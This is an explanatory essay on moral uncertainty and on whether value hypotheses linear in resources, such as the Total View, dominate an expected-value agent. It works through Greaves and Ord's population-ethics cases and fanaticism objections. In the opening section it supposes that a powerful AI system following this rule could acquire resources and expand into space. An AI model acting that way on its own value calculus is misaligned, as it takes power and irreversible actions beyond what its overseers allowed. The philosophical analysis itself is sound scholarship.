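# Whether value hypotheses that grow with resources dominate an agent uncertain about what is valuable

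## How an agent can act on several ideas of what is valuable

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is good or right that would remain even if a person knew all the relevant facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members may know exactly what the tax would cost people alive now and how much harm it would spare people born later, and still not know how to weigh one against the other. They cannot wait for philosophers to settle the matter, because leaving emissions untaxed is also a choice.

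An agent uncertain about what is valuable can use a method from the theory of choice under risk. It gives each account of value a probability, multiplies an option's value on each account by that probability, and adds up the results. On some accounts, including total utilitarianism, every additional populated planet is worth as much as the last, so the amount a decision could gain or lose grows with the resources within reach, while on other accounts that amount has a limit. The agent may therefore end up acting as a total utilitarian would, even if it thinks total utilitarianism improbable, which many people find surprising and some find unacceptable. For a powerful AI system, acting that way could mean acquiring resources and expanding into space. Philosophers disagree about whether the method has this result, and about what to conclude if it does.

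### The mixture

An agent here is anything that chooses between options based on its beliefs and values, such as a person, a government or an AI system. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, observe that both human and artificial agents are uncertain about their own values, and that scholars have studied this far less than uncertainty about facts.

Suppose such an agent takes several value hypotheses seriously. A value hypothesis is a candidate account of how good each outcome is. The agent's credence in a hypothesis is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the agent gives to its being correct. Write $c_i$ for the credence in hypothesis $i$ and $V_i(a)$ for the value of option $a$ on that hypothesis. The mixture is the credence-weighted sum of all the hypotheses, used as one value function:

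$$V(a) = \sum_i c_i\,V_i(a)$$

Under the expected-value rule, the agent chooses the option that scores highest on the mixture. MacAskill and colleagues call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, and Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, call it the expected moral value approach. If the agent is also unsure what an option would lead to, $V_i(a)$ is an average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

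Each hypothesis in the sum must assign numbers to outcomes in a way that makes it meaningful to call one improvement, say, three times as large as another. Greaves and Ord therefore leave out hypotheses that only rank outcomes from better to worse, as well as hypotheses that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. They concede that leaving out the latter is a fairly serious restriction in practice. The hypotheses also concern only how good outcomes are, so someone could accept one in full and still hold that promises or rights limit what a person may do to bring about good outcomes.

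MacAskill and colleagues raise two difficulties for an agent that follows only the hypothesis it finds most likely, instead of adding the hypotheses up. One arises when a theory is split into versions. Suppose someone must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which favours killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so by this rule she should kill. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two versions, which agree about this case, and splits her credence evenly between them. The theory that forbids killing is now the likeliest, at 40% against 30% and 30%, so by the same rule she should not kill, although she has learnt nothing relevant to the case. The mixture avoids this problem, because two versions with the same values and credence 0.3 each contribute as much as one version did at 0.6.

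Their other difficulty concerns hedging. Suppose a doctor can give a drug to a human patient, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it between them, and she thinks it as likely as not that chimpanzee welfare matters morally. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on either view, while each of the other choices is right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. If a right choice counts as, say, 0, a slight wrong as −1 and an extreme wrong as −100, splitting has an expected value of −1 and each of the other choices has −50. The expected-value rule therefore recommends splitting, which is best on neither hypothesis but seems to be what a careful doctor would do. An agent that always follows a single theory would never choose it.

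Both cases show that the size of a possible mistake should count alongside its probability, but not that an agent should combine the two by calculating expected value. MacAskill and colleagues defend that rule by analogy with uncertainty about facts, where it is standard. They argue that it also applies to truths that could not have been otherwise, including those of mathematics and morality. For example, someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if that digit is 7, even though the digit is not a matter of chance.

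Designers of AI agents arrived at a similar sum while working on a practical problem. An agent that maximises one fixed goal will pursue it as written, including any errors or omissions. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, noted that coding values directly into an agent is very hard and that mistakes could have strongly negative consequences, so several researchers had suggested that agents learn their values instead. One of them, Dewey (2011), proposed in *Learning What to Value* giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions, which each assign a number to a course of events, and a probability for each function. In the passage quoted on LessWrong's *value learning* page, these probabilities depend on the agent's history of interaction with its surroundings, and the agent calculates an expected value over the pool. New evidence can therefore correct a bad starting guess,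 which is impossible for an agent with one function that never changes.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell expects a machine that is uncertain about its true objective to be more controllable and more deferential to people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences, which it does not know at first. Uncertainty about what people prefer differs from a philosopher's uncertainty about whether total utilitarianism is correct, but the same weighted sum can represent either. More recently, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied Russell's proposal in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, through the problems of designing an AI agent that assists a human and of shutting such an agent down.

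### Stakes, resources and four kinds of hypothesis

The stakes of a choice between $a$ and $b$ on a given hypothesis are how much better $a$ is than $b$ according to that hypothesis, $V_i(a) - V_i(b)$. The mixture ranks $a$ above $b$ when the sum of the stakes, each multiplied by the credence in its hypothesis, is positive. Greaves and Ord compare this with locking a bicycle. The chance of theft on any given day is probably below 5%, but people lock the bicycle anyway because turning a key takes so little effort and losing the bicycle would be so much worse.

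If a hypothesis makes every option equally good, its stakes are zero, and it doesn't affect how the agent ranks the options, whatever credence the agent gives it. An agent with credence 0.999 in such a hypothesis will choose exactly as if it had divided all its credence among the other hypotheses in the same proportions as before.

Accessible resources are the matter, energy, space and time that a civilisation or agent could ever use. They include a planet that settlers could reach in a million years, but not a galaxy too distant for any ship to reach. Let $R$ be the amount of these resources and $V^*(R)$ the greatest value achievable with them. Value hypotheses differ greatly in how $V^*(R)$ changes as $R$ increases. In the examples here, $R$ is a number of planets, each able to support a billion people.

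**Linear hypotheses.** Here the best achievable value grows in proportion to accessible resources:

$$V^*(R) = kR$$

where $k$ is the value of the best use of one unit. The standard example is what philosophers call the Total View, the account of value within total utilitarianism, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being. If each inhabitant has a well-being of 50, every planet adds 50 billion units, and the thousandth adds as much as the first. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how hard it would be to achieve a very good future, describes the feature that makes this work: at a large enough scale, each parcel of resources contributes to the total independently of all the others.

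**Bounded hypotheses.** On these, value cannot exceed a fixed ceiling $B$ however many resources people use:

$$V^*(R) \le B$$

Value might rise as $B \times R/(R+1)$, for example. One planet then achieves half of the ceiling, nine achieve 90% and ninety-nine achieve 99%, so all further planets together add less than 1%. The philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed a similar view, in which value is average well-being multiplied by a function of population size that levels off. This view has a firm ceiling only if average well-being has a limit. Forethought illustrates the contrast with linear hypotheses using a scale on which human extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. A flourishing civilisation that never leaves the solar system scores 0.8 on its illustrative bounded view and 0.0001 on its unbounded view.

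**Person-affecting hypotheses.** These count only people who already exist, or who will exist whatever the agent chooses. If $P$ is the set of those people and $w_j$ is the well-being of person $j$, then

$$V = \sum_{j \in P} w_j$$

Suppose the present generation gives up some comfort to send settlers to other planets. On a hypothesis that counts only people alive now or in the past, the lost comfort counts in full but the settlers' descendants add no value, so settling a thousand planets is no better than settling ten. Since nobody can enlarge this group, the value at stake is limited, unless its members' lives could improve indefinitely as resources grew.

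**Critical-level hypotheses.** These are linear hypotheses on which a new life adds value only if its well-being exceeds a set level $\alpha$:

$$V = \sum_j (w_j - \alpha)$$

where the sum now runs over everyone who ever lives. If $\alpha$ is 20, a new person with a well-being of 50 adds 30. A new person with a well-being of 15 subtracts 5, even though that person's life is worth living and harms nobody else's. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives back the Total View, which is why Greaves and Ord treat the Total View as one member of this family.

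### A small case

Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in a bounded hypothesis and 0.1 in a linear one. It can choose a modest option, such as improving life on Earth, or expansion to other planets. The modest option gains 1 if the bounded hypothesis is true and, for simplicity, nothing if the linear one is true. Expansion gains nothing if the bounded hypothesis is true and 5 if the linear one is true.

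| Option | Gain on the bounded hypothesis (credence 0.9) | Gain on the linear hypothesis (credence 0.1) | Score on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest option | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Expansion | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Expansion, with ten times the linear gain | 0 | 50 | 5 |

With a linear gain of 5, the modest option has the higher expected value, 0.9 against 0.5. If the gain rises to 50, expansion has the higher expected value, 5 against 0.9, even though the agent still thinks the bounded hypothesis is nine times as likely as the linear one. Expansion becomes the better option once the linear gain passes 9, because at that point the ratio of the stakes equals the ratio of the credences. An agent with credence 0.01 in the linear hypothesis and 0.99 in the bounded one would keep to the modest option at a gain of 50 and switch to expansion once the gain passed 99.

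The result depends partly on the zeros in the table. The modest option might well also gain 1 on the linear hypothesis, since people on Earth count there too. It would then score 1.0 on the mixture, and expansion would need a linear gain of more than 10 to beat it. This changes the threshold only slightly. The comparison makes a much larger assumption, which is that a gain of 1 on one hypothesis and a gain of 5 on the other are amounts of the same thing.

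The hypotheses don't obviously guarantee this. As Greaves and Ord explain, a hypothesis on its face settles only which outcomes are better and how the differences between them compare, so multiplying all its values by the same positive number appears to leave it unchanged. But multiplying the bounded values by 100 gives the modest option a score of 90 and expansion a score of 5, even in the last row of the table. (Adding a constant to every value on one hypothesis doesn't matter, since it raises every option's score equally.) The sum therefore needs a common scale, a unit that allows values from different hypotheses to be added together. MacAskill and colleagues call hypotheses that can be compared in this way "unit-comparable". Philosophers have proposed several ways to find a common scale, and a few deny that one exists.

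Given a scale, the case depends on where the 5 and the 50 come from. An agent's credences depend on arguments about value, and they need not change when astronomers discover that ships could reach ten times as many planets as previously thought. But on a linear hypothesis, the value of settling all of those planets would rise tenfold. What happens to the agent's choices as the resources within reach grow?

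## The argument that hypotheses linear in resources come to decide

As the resources within reach grow, an agent that follows the expected-value rule needs less and less credence in a linear hypothesis before it acts on it. With ten times as many planets, it needs roughly a tenth of the credence. Eventually a hypothesis that the agent thinks very unlikely can settle how the mixture ranks its options. This is what dominance means here, and Greaves and Ord call it "overpowering". (Decision theorists also use "dominance" for something else, an option that is at least as good as another in every possible state of the world.)

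### How the threshold falls

Suppose an agent has credence $p$ in a linear hypothesis and divides the remaining $1-p$ among bounded and person-affecting hypotheses. It must choose between staying on one planet and expanding to every planet within reach. On the linear hypothesis, expansion gains about $kR$, where $R$ is the number of planets and $k$ is the value of settling one. (The exact figure is $k(R-1)$, since people occupy one planet either way.) On the rival hypotheses, expansion may be a loss, because it uses effort that could have improved life on Earth. Let $L$ be the most that expansion could lose on any of them, however large $R$ becomes. Expansion then scores higher on the mixture whenever

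$$p\,kR > (1-p)\,L$$

Dividing both sides by $(1-p)\,kR$ gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{L}{kR}$$

The left side is the odds on the linear hypothesis, meaning its credence divided by the credence in all its rivals. The right side is the threshold, which halves when $R$ doubles.

| Gain on the linear hypothesis, as a multiple of $L$ | Odds needed | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 16.7% |
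| 50 | 1 to 50 | 1.96% |
| 5,000 | 1 to 5,000 | 0.02% |
| 5 million | 1 to 5 million | 0.00002% |

The first two rows repeat the small case of the modest option and expansion, where a credence of 0.1 was too low to favor expansion at a gain of 5 but more than enough at a gain of 50.

The threshold falls this way only if $L$ stays fixed while $R$ grows. If the possible loss on the rival hypotheses doubled whenever the number of planets doubled, the threshold would never move. The common scale must also stay fixed as $R$ grows, though a one-time change to it only delays dominance. For example, if the agent decides that one unit of bounded value is worth a thousand units of linear value, $L$ becomes a thousand times larger and the linear hypothesis needs a thousand times as many planets to win, but the threshold still falls in proportion as $R$ grows.

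Expansion might also fail. If the attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the expected gain on the linear hypothesis is $s\,kR$, and the threshold becomes $L/(s\,kR)$. A one in a thousand chance of reaching a million planets therefore counts for as much as a certainty of reaching a thousand. If the agent is also unsure of $R$, it uses the probability-weighted average of its estimates. For example, if it assigns 99% probability to ten planets being within reach and 1% to a million, the average is about 10,000, nearly all of it from the less likely estimate.

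### For any credence, or for any amount of resources

It is easy to overstate this result by saying that the linear hypothesis decides whatever its probability. Rearranging the threshold shows what is true. Expansion scores higher once

$$R > \frac{(1-p)\,L}{p\,k}$$

For any credence above zero, the right side is a finite number, so some amount of resources exceeds it. With $L$ and $k$ both equal to 1, a credence of 1% requires more than 99 planets, and a credence of one in a million requires more than 999,999. But no single amount of resources is enough for every credence above zero. If a million planets are within reach, an agent with a credence of one in a billion will not expand, since its expected gain is about a thousandth of its expected loss.

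An actual agent can reach only a fixed, finite amount of resources, even if it doesn't know how much, so a low enough credence in the linear hypothesis would not change its choices. The linear hypothesis dominates "whatever its probability" only in the limit, as resources grow without bound. For any real decision, the agent has to compare its credence with the threshold above which the linear hypothesis would change its choice.

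A hypothesis with infinite stakes, by contrast, would determine the agent's choice at any probability above zero, because any positive credence multiplied by an infinite value is still infinite. Greaves and Ord note that earlier writers had already pointed this out. They add that a hypothesis can also dominate when every stake is finite, so an agent can't escape dominance just by ruling out infinite values as meaningless.

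Others who defend the expected-value rule are also careful about very small credences. When MacAskill and colleagues work out the rule's implications for practical ethics, they assume that the agent does not combine a very small credence in a theory with very high stakes on it. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) discusses an agent unsure how large one theory's stakes are. He finds it somewhat plausible that the version with the larger stakes will mostly determine the agent's choice, but thinks this still depends on the agent's exact credences.

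### The views that Greaves and Ord compare

So far $L$ has been an assumption. Greaves and Ord examine whether it holds for the accounts of population value that philosophers have proposed. Their populations include everyone who ever lives in a given outcome. For a population $X$, $|X|$ is the number of people and $\bar{X}$ is their average well-being.

| View | Value of an outcome | What it means |
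|---|---|---|
| Total | $\bar{X}\,\lvert X\rvert$ | The sum of everyone's well-being |
| Average | $\bar{X}$ | Average well-being, whatever the number of people |
| Variable Value I | $\bar{X}\,g(\lvert X\rvert)$ | Average well-being times a function of population size that levels off |
| Variable Value II | $f(\bar{X})\,g(\lvert X\rvert)$ | The same, but gains in average well-being also count for less as the average rises |
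| Presentism | $\bar{P}\,\lvert P\rvert$ | The sum of well-being among people who exist at the time of the choice |
| Necessitarianism | $\bar{N}\,\lvert N\rvert$ | The sum of well-being among people who will exist whichever option the agent chooses |

Both $f$ and $g$ rise ever more slowly, and $g$ also approaches an upper limit. Both Variable Value views come from Hurka, and they resemble the Total View for small populations and the Average View for large ones. Presentism and Necessitarianism are the person-affecting views. They differ over, for example, a child who will be born next year whatever anyone decides. The child counts under Necessitarianism but not yet under Presentism.

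Greaves and Ord say they list every view they knew of that met their restrictions and that someone had defended and stated precisely enough to write as a function. Besides the exclusions already described, they leave out views that rank outcomes in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. They also leave out views on which an outcome's value depends on which outcome actually comes about, though they expect that including these would not change the result. Versions of the listed views that give extra weight to the badly off behave like the originals.

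### Adding one person

In the simplest of their three scenarios, an agent can bring one more person into existence without affecting anyone else. The new person's life is worth living but below the average. Suppose $n$ people exist already with an average well-being of 50, and the new person would have 10. On the Total View this is a gain of 10, whatever $n$ is. On the Average View it is a loss, because the average falls by

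$$50 - \frac{50n + 10}{n+1} = \frac{40}{n+1}$$

With 9 people at first, the average falls by 4. With 999 it falls by 0.04, and with 8 billion by 5 billionths. On the Variable Value views the difference also shrinks towards zero, since the average barely changes and $g$ has almost levelled off. On Presentism and Necessitarianism the difference is exactly zero, because the new person doesn't count and nobody else's life changes.

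On the Total View the stakes are therefore $(n+1)/4$ times as large as on the Average View, and this ratio goes to infinity as $n$ grows. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in the Average View and 1% in the Total View, and values a point of average well-being the same as a point of total well-being. It would turn the new person away from a community of 300 and accept them into a community of 400.

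Hurka and others designed variable value views partly to fit the common intuition that adding someone with a below-average life improves a small population but makes a large one worse. An agent that divides its credence between the Average and Total Views does the opposite, siding with the Average View when few people exist and with the Total View when many do.

### Risking extinction

In the next scenario, the present generation can take an action that slightly raises its own well-being but adds a small chance $q$ that no later generation will exist. Greaves and Ord call taking the action Risky and refraining from it Safe. Let $C$ be the present population, $\Delta$ the gain in well-being for each of its members, and $D$ the population that would exist in the future. On the Total View, Safe is better than Risky by

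$$q\,\bar{D}\,|D| - \Delta\,|C|$$

The first term is the expected loss of future lives, which grows in proportion to the number of future people. The second term is what the present generation would give up, which doesn't depend on the future. On Presentism and Necessitarianism only the second term counts, so Risky is better by $\Delta\,|C|$ however many people would come later.

Greaves and Ord assume that future people would be better off than present people, even after the gain, so a large future population raises the average and the Average View also ranks Safe higher. As the future population grows, the difference on the Average View approaches a finite limit, $q$ times the gap in well-being between future and present people. The Variable Value views also come to rank Safe higher, by a limited amount because $g$ has a ceiling. The only serious opposition to Safe therefore comes from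 the person-affecting views, and their stakes do not grow. The ratio of the Total View's stakes to theirs again goes to infinity, but this time because the Total View's stakes rise, rather than because the rivals' stakes fall, as they did with one added person.

### Settling other planets

The last scenario comes closest to the choice between the modest option and expansion. The people alive when humanity could first settle other planets must accept somewhat lower well-being to pay for the missions. If they do, $n$ settlements come into being, each with population $G$. Later generations on Earth live the same lives either way. If $E$ is the generation that pays and $\Delta$ is now each member's loss, settlement gains

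$$n\,\bar{G}\,|G| - \Delta\,|E|$$

on the Total View, which rises by the same amount with every settlement. This holds even if the settlers' lives are much worse than lives on Earth, provided they are worth living.

On the person-affecting views, settlement loses $\Delta\,|E|$ in value, however many settlements follow. The Average View's verdict depends on how well the settlers live, which Greaves and Ord think is very unclear in advance. If the settlers have a well-being of 10 while people who stay on Earth have 50, each new settlement pulls the average down, but only towards 10, so the loss can never reach 40. The loss is also limited on the Variable Value views. With enough settlements, an agent will therefore favour settling if it has any non-zero credence in the Total View and the rest of its credence in the other views on the list.

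Real missions might fail, and a decision would usually make settlement only somewhat more likely. Greaves and Ord point out that this doesn't change the result in the limit, because the difference in score between the two options grows without bound. If the possible population is large enough, the Total View will also decide between options that differ only slightly in the chance of settlement.

They add that every increase in numbers improves the standing of the option that the Total View ranks higher, so the agent's ranking can't keep switching back and forth. The first claim is slightly too strong in the settlement case if most of the agent's credence is in the Average View. The first few settlements can lower the average enough to outweigh the gain in total well-being, which has little weight in the mixture, so the score for settling may fall before it rises. But there is a limit to how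 far the average can fall, while each settlement adds the same amount of total well-being, so settling stays ahead once it has the higher score.

### What a rival view would need

A rival view can prevent the Total View from dominating in the extinction and settlement cases only if it values the Total View's preferred option less than the alternative, by an amount that grows without limit as the population grows. Greaves and Ord give an artificial example, the Reverse Total View, which assigns each outcome the negative of its value on the Total View. On a scale where the two views have equal and opposite stakes, equal credence in each would cancel them out, and the agent's other hypotheses would decide. Slightly higher credence in the Reverse Total View would make it dominate.

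Nobody defends the Reverse Total View, and Greaves and Ord call it completely implausible. They doubt that any serious candidate shares this feature, though they have no proof. In the extinction case, a view with this feature would rank Risky above Safe by a margin that keeps growing as more future people are put in danger. The one partial exception they know of is a critical-level hypothesis with a high critical level, on which many mediocre lives make an outcome worse in proportion to their number.

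Greaves and Ord's claim also concerns only these cases, where the number of people grows. They accept that in other decisions the stakes are much higher on some rival view than on the Total View, so the Total View is the one that has no influence. They cite examples from the philosopher Larry Temkin.

### When the Average View becomes nearly linear

Some of an agent's credence in the Total View's rivals may not count against expansion. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, study what the Average View and similar views imply when a choice leaves many lives, which they call the background population, unaffected.

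They begin with a case that has no background population. Ten billion people each have a well-being of 1. An agent can raise all of them to 2, or leave them as they are and create $n$ new people with a well-being of 1.5. On the Average View, raising everyone to 2 is better for every $n$, since creating the new people always leaves the average below 1.5. Now suppose that ten trillion other people also exist, with an average well-being of 0, and that the agent can't affect them. Raising the ten billion to 2 brings the overall average to about 0.002, while creating 100 billion new people brings it to about 0.016, so the Average View now ranks creating the new people higher.

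The reason is that a small addition to a very large population barely changes the number that the total is divided by. If the background population $Z$ is much larger than the added population $X$, the average changes by about

$$\frac{|X|\,(\bar{X} - \bar{Z})}{|Z|}$$

When the background population is large, the value that the Average View assigns to adding people is roughly proportional to the number added. Each new person counts for their well-being minus the background average, so the Average View ranks options as a critical-level hypothesis would, with the background average as the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas prove that this holds for the Average View and both Variable Value views as the background population grows.

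They also argue that the real background population is large because it includes animals that lived in the past. Assuming that 100 billion wild mammals were alive at any time and that a tenth of them died each year, they estimate that at least $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago. Weighting each animal by its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex, so that a mouse counts for much less than a human, reduces the estimate to about $10^{13}$, still a thousand times the number of people alive today.

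To apply this to extinction, Tarsney and Thomas calculate how much well-being the present generation should give up, on the Average View, for a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. They assume 10 billion present people with a well-being of 1, $10^{17}$ future people with a well-being of 2, a background average of 0 and an initial 50% chance of catastrophe. For a reduction of 1 in 100,000, their rates give the following sacrifices.

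| Background population | Sacrifice per unit of probability | Worthwhile sacrifice for a reduction of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.002% of present well-being |
| $10^{13}$ | 4,000 | 4% |
| $10^{20}$ | 20 million | More than all of it |

On a critical-level hypothesis with its level at the background average, the rate is also 20 million. With the middle figure for the background population, extinction matters far more on the Average View than it would with no background, but much less than on the linear hypothesis. The future population in the example is larger than the background, and beyond that point adding more future people makes almost no difference. The importance of extinction on the Average View is therefore still limited, though the limit can be very high.

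On the Average View, whether adding people with good lives is an improvement depends on who is in the background population. If most of those lives belonged to small wild animals, the average could be close to zero or below it, and adding people with good lives would raise it. If most belonged to flourishing alien civilisations, the average could be so high that adding human settlers would lower it. Tarsney and Thomas regard any claim about this as highly speculative. A defender of the Average View could count only lives that the agent's choices could still affect, which would exclude past animals. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. They also show that two agents who accept this restricted view but choose at different times can together bring about a result that both consider worse than another they could have brought about.

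These figures overstate the effect for an agent that divides its credence among several views. The formula divides by $|Z|$, so if the views share a fixed scale, a large background makes every difference in value on the Average View tiny, whichever option is better. The result matters most to an agent that puts nearly all its credence in the Average View, or that enlarges that view's scale to give it the same influence as the others.

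### Whether real numbers reach the threshold

The limit results show that some population is large enough, but not whether any population that could exist is. Greaves and Ord try to answer this with two rough estimates, one for extinction and one for settlement. To keep the estimates simple, they consider an agent that divides its credence between the Total View and a person-affecting view. They expect that including the other views would greatly complicate the calculation without changing its general result.

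For extinction, they suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people born each century who each live for 100 years. That makes 10,000 centuries and 70 trillion future people. The present generation of 7 billion can give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being and thereby reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. Taking one person's lifetime well-being as the unit:

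- The reduction in risk saves $70 \text{ trillion} \times 1/100{,}000 = 700$ million lives on average.
- The sacrifice costs $7 \text{ billion} \times 0.001 = 7$ million lives.

On the person-affecting view, the safe option loses 7 million. On the Total View, which also counts present people, it loses the same 7 million but gains 700 million, for a net gain of 693 million. This net gain is 99 times the loss, so the agent should choose the safe option if its credence in the Total View is more than about 1% of its credence in the person-affecting view.

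The ratio is the number of future generations multiplied by the reduction in risk and divided by the share of well-being given up, minus one for the sacrifice itself. If humanity could expect to last only 10,000 more years, the two options would be equally good on the Total View, and with any shorter future the risky one would be better. If humanity could expect a billion more years, the ratio would be about 100,000. Greaves and Ord consider a million years conservative. The average mammal species lasts one to two million years, Earth should remain habitable for roughly a billion, and even a small chance of lasting that long raises the expected figure considerably. But they assume that a sacrifice of 0.1% would reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000 without basing this on any particular policy. If the same sacrifice reduced the risk by only 1 in a million, the ratio would fall from 99 to 9, and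 the agent would need about 10% credence in the Total View.

For settlement, they suppose that humanity could reach one in a million of the planets in our galaxy, or about 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years on average, has a tenth of Earth's population and offers half the quality of life. To start this, people on Earth accept a 10% lower quality of life for 100 years. Taking as the unit the well-being of Earth's whole population over one year:

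- The settlements produce $100{,}000 \times 200{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1$ billion units.
- The sacrifice costs $0.1 \times 100 = 10$ units.

The ratio is 100 million, so settling would be better on the mixture for any agent whose credence in the Total View is more than about 1 in 100 million. Greaves and Ord say that the conclusion would still hold with much less favourable numbers, such as ten settlements that each last a thousand years. The gain would then be 500 units and the ratio 49, so an agent would need about 2% credence in the Total View. That is low, but they also say that a reasonable person's credence in views of this kind should probably be at least 1%, and someone with 1% credence in the Total View and the rest in the person-affecting view would not settle.

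The ratio in the main estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the sacrifice on Earth starts a chain in which each settlement founds others until they reach all 100,000 planets. Suppose instead that people on Earth had to give up 10 units of well-being for every settlement. A generation that gave up all its well-being for a century would lose 100 units, enough for only ten settlements. Each would produce 10,000 units, so the ratio would be about 1,000 instead of 100 million. Additional planets within reach would make no difference, because present people would have no more well-being to give up to settle them. The threshold keeps falling as resources grow only if the sacrifice required of present people doesn't grow with them.

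The estimate also treats it as certain that the settlers' lives are worth living, that later generations on Earth lose nothing, and that nobody would have settled the planets anyway. Both estimates count a unit of a living person's well-being equally on the two views, and Greaves and Ord say that some other ways of putting the views on a common scale make dominance considerably harder to reach.

They also leave out the chance that settlement fails, which would reduce the ratio in proportion to the chance of success. With 1% credence in the Total View and 99% in the person-affecting view, the agent needs a ratio of 99 to favour the sacrifice. It would therefore still favour a 10% lower quality of life for everyone on Earth for a century if settlement had only a two in a million chance of success. The probability that the Total View is correct and settlement succeeds would then be 1 in 50 million.

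## The objection that expected value is the wrong rule here

If a generation lived worse for a century in exchange for a 1 in 50 million chance that the Total View is correct and settlement succeeds, it would be applying the expected-value rule correctly, but many people would still think it had chosen badly. If the rule leads to choices that seem absurd, that is a reason to doubt it, even if each step of the reasoning looked natural.

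### Pascal's mugging

Nick Bostrom described the best-known case of this kind, which Greaves and Ord adapt. An unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for her wallet and promises in return any finite benefit she names, claiming that he has secret powers to deliver it. Suppose the wallet is worth 100 units to her and she gives his story a probability of one in a trillion. If she asks for a thousand trillion units, her expected gain is 1,000 units, so under the expected value rule she should hand over the wallet. If she found the story a million times less likely, she could ask for a million times as much. For any fixed credence above zero, some promise is large enough for its expected value to outweigh the wallet.

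The linear hypothesis has the same structure, with accessible resources in place of the promised benefit. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls a decision theory fanatical when it lets options with a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominate an agent's choices. A moral theory can dominate in the same way if the stakes on it are high enough. In an example from Greaves and Ord, someone is more than 99.9999% sure that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely bad, but has a tiny credence in a hypothesis on which it is extremely good. If the stakes on the second hypothesis are high enough, then under the rule this person should burn the cats, which almost nobody would accept. Greaves and Ord agree that the rule is wrong in such a case.

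An agent could keep a hypothesis from dominating by giving it a credence of exactly zero. On the usual understanding of probability, that means being certain that no evidence could change one's mind. MacAskill and colleagues reject zero credence even for moral theories they believe are false, because they can imagine relevant evidence, such as all their intellectual peers accepting the theory after long reflection. Zero credence is even harder to defend for the Total View, which a sizeable minority of specialists accept.

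### The Effective Repugnant Conclusion

The Total View implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. On this view, for any population, however large and well off, there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living, because enough small amounts of well-being add up to more than any given total. Much of the later work on population ethics has tried to find a view that avoids this conclusion.

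The Total View can determine how an agent ranks populations by expected value even if the agent thinks that view improbable. Suppose 10 billion people each have a well-being of 100, and the alternative is a huge population whose members each have a well-being of 1. The agent has 99% credence in the Average View and 1% in the Total View, and values a point of average well-being the same as a point of total well-being. On the Total View, the alternative is better once it contains more than a trillion people. Its expected value is higher once it contains about 10,000 more than that, because 1% of 10,000 extra units of total well-being outweighs 99% of a 99-point fall in the average. If each point of average well-being counted for 10 billion times as much, the alternative would need about 100 trillion people to have the higher expected value.

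For any population, the mixture ranks some population of barely worthwhile lives above it, which Greaves and Ord call the Effective Repugnant Conclusion. They point out that the expected-value rule does not strictly imply this conclusion, because the agent may also have some credence in critical-level hypotheses. Several such hypotheses act in the mixture like a single one whose critical level is the average of theirs, weighted by credence. For example, an agent with 40% credence in the Total View, which has a critical level of 0, and 10% in a hypothesis with a critical level of 20 ranks options as if it had 50% credence in a hypothesis with a level of 4. Lives with a well-being of 1 then count against an outcome, so no number of them could make it the better one.

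They concede that the rule implies a weaker version, in which the lives are barely above the agent's effective critical level. In the example, a large enough population of people who each have a well-being of just over 4 would outrank any population of flourishing people. The concession matters more when that level is low. If nearly all of an agent's credence within this family is in the Total View, its effective level is close to zero and the two versions hardly differ.

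Greaves and Ord offer a partial defence. On most rival views the flourishing population is only modestly better, while on the Total View there is no limit to how much better the larger population can be. A mixture of these views could therefore have good reason to rank the larger population higher even if the original Repugnant Conclusion is false. They expect many people who dislike the original to dislike the effective version too.

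### House insurance

Greaves and Ord do not think these cases discredit the rule in the decisions they care about. Expected utility theory explains why it is sensible for people to insure their homes, although the chance that they will ever claim is well under 1%. Someone who concludes from the mugging that the theory is faulty should therefore look for a repair that affects only extremely small probabilities of extremely high stakes, so that ordinary small probabilities still count.

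They then argue that extinction and settlement resemble the house rather than the mugger. Because population ethics is so unsettled, they suggest a credence of at least about 1% in the Total and critical-level views, whereas anyone's credence that burning cats is extremely good should be well under 0.0001%. The rule also overturns only mild preferences in these cases, since most people already think that extinction would be very bad and that settling space would be neutral at worst.

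This reply works for the extinction estimate, where the Total View prevails only at a credence of about 1% or more. In the settlement estimate, an agent with a credence of one in a million would still accept the sacrifice, because the expected gain would be about 100 times the expected loss. Greaves and Ord treat that same credence as too low to take seriously in their cats example. For credences between one in 100 million and 1%, the reply depends on the claim that no reasonable person has so low a credence. It gives someone who does have one no reason to follow the rule.

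The reply also covers only uncertainty about value. If settlement will probably fail, the sacrifice may be as unlikely to do any good as the one in many versions of the mugging, even with 1% credence in the Total View.

Insurance doesn't quite support the linear hypothesis either. A policy usually costs more than the average payout, so a homeowner who cared only about expected money would not buy one. Buying one makes sense because losing a house hurts far more than paying many small premiums, which means that money matters less the more of it someone has. A linear hypothesis has no such diminishing returns. Acting on a chance below 1% can be sensible, as it is with insurance, but it doesn't follow that an agent should let stakes grow without limit and multiply them by ever smaller probabilities.

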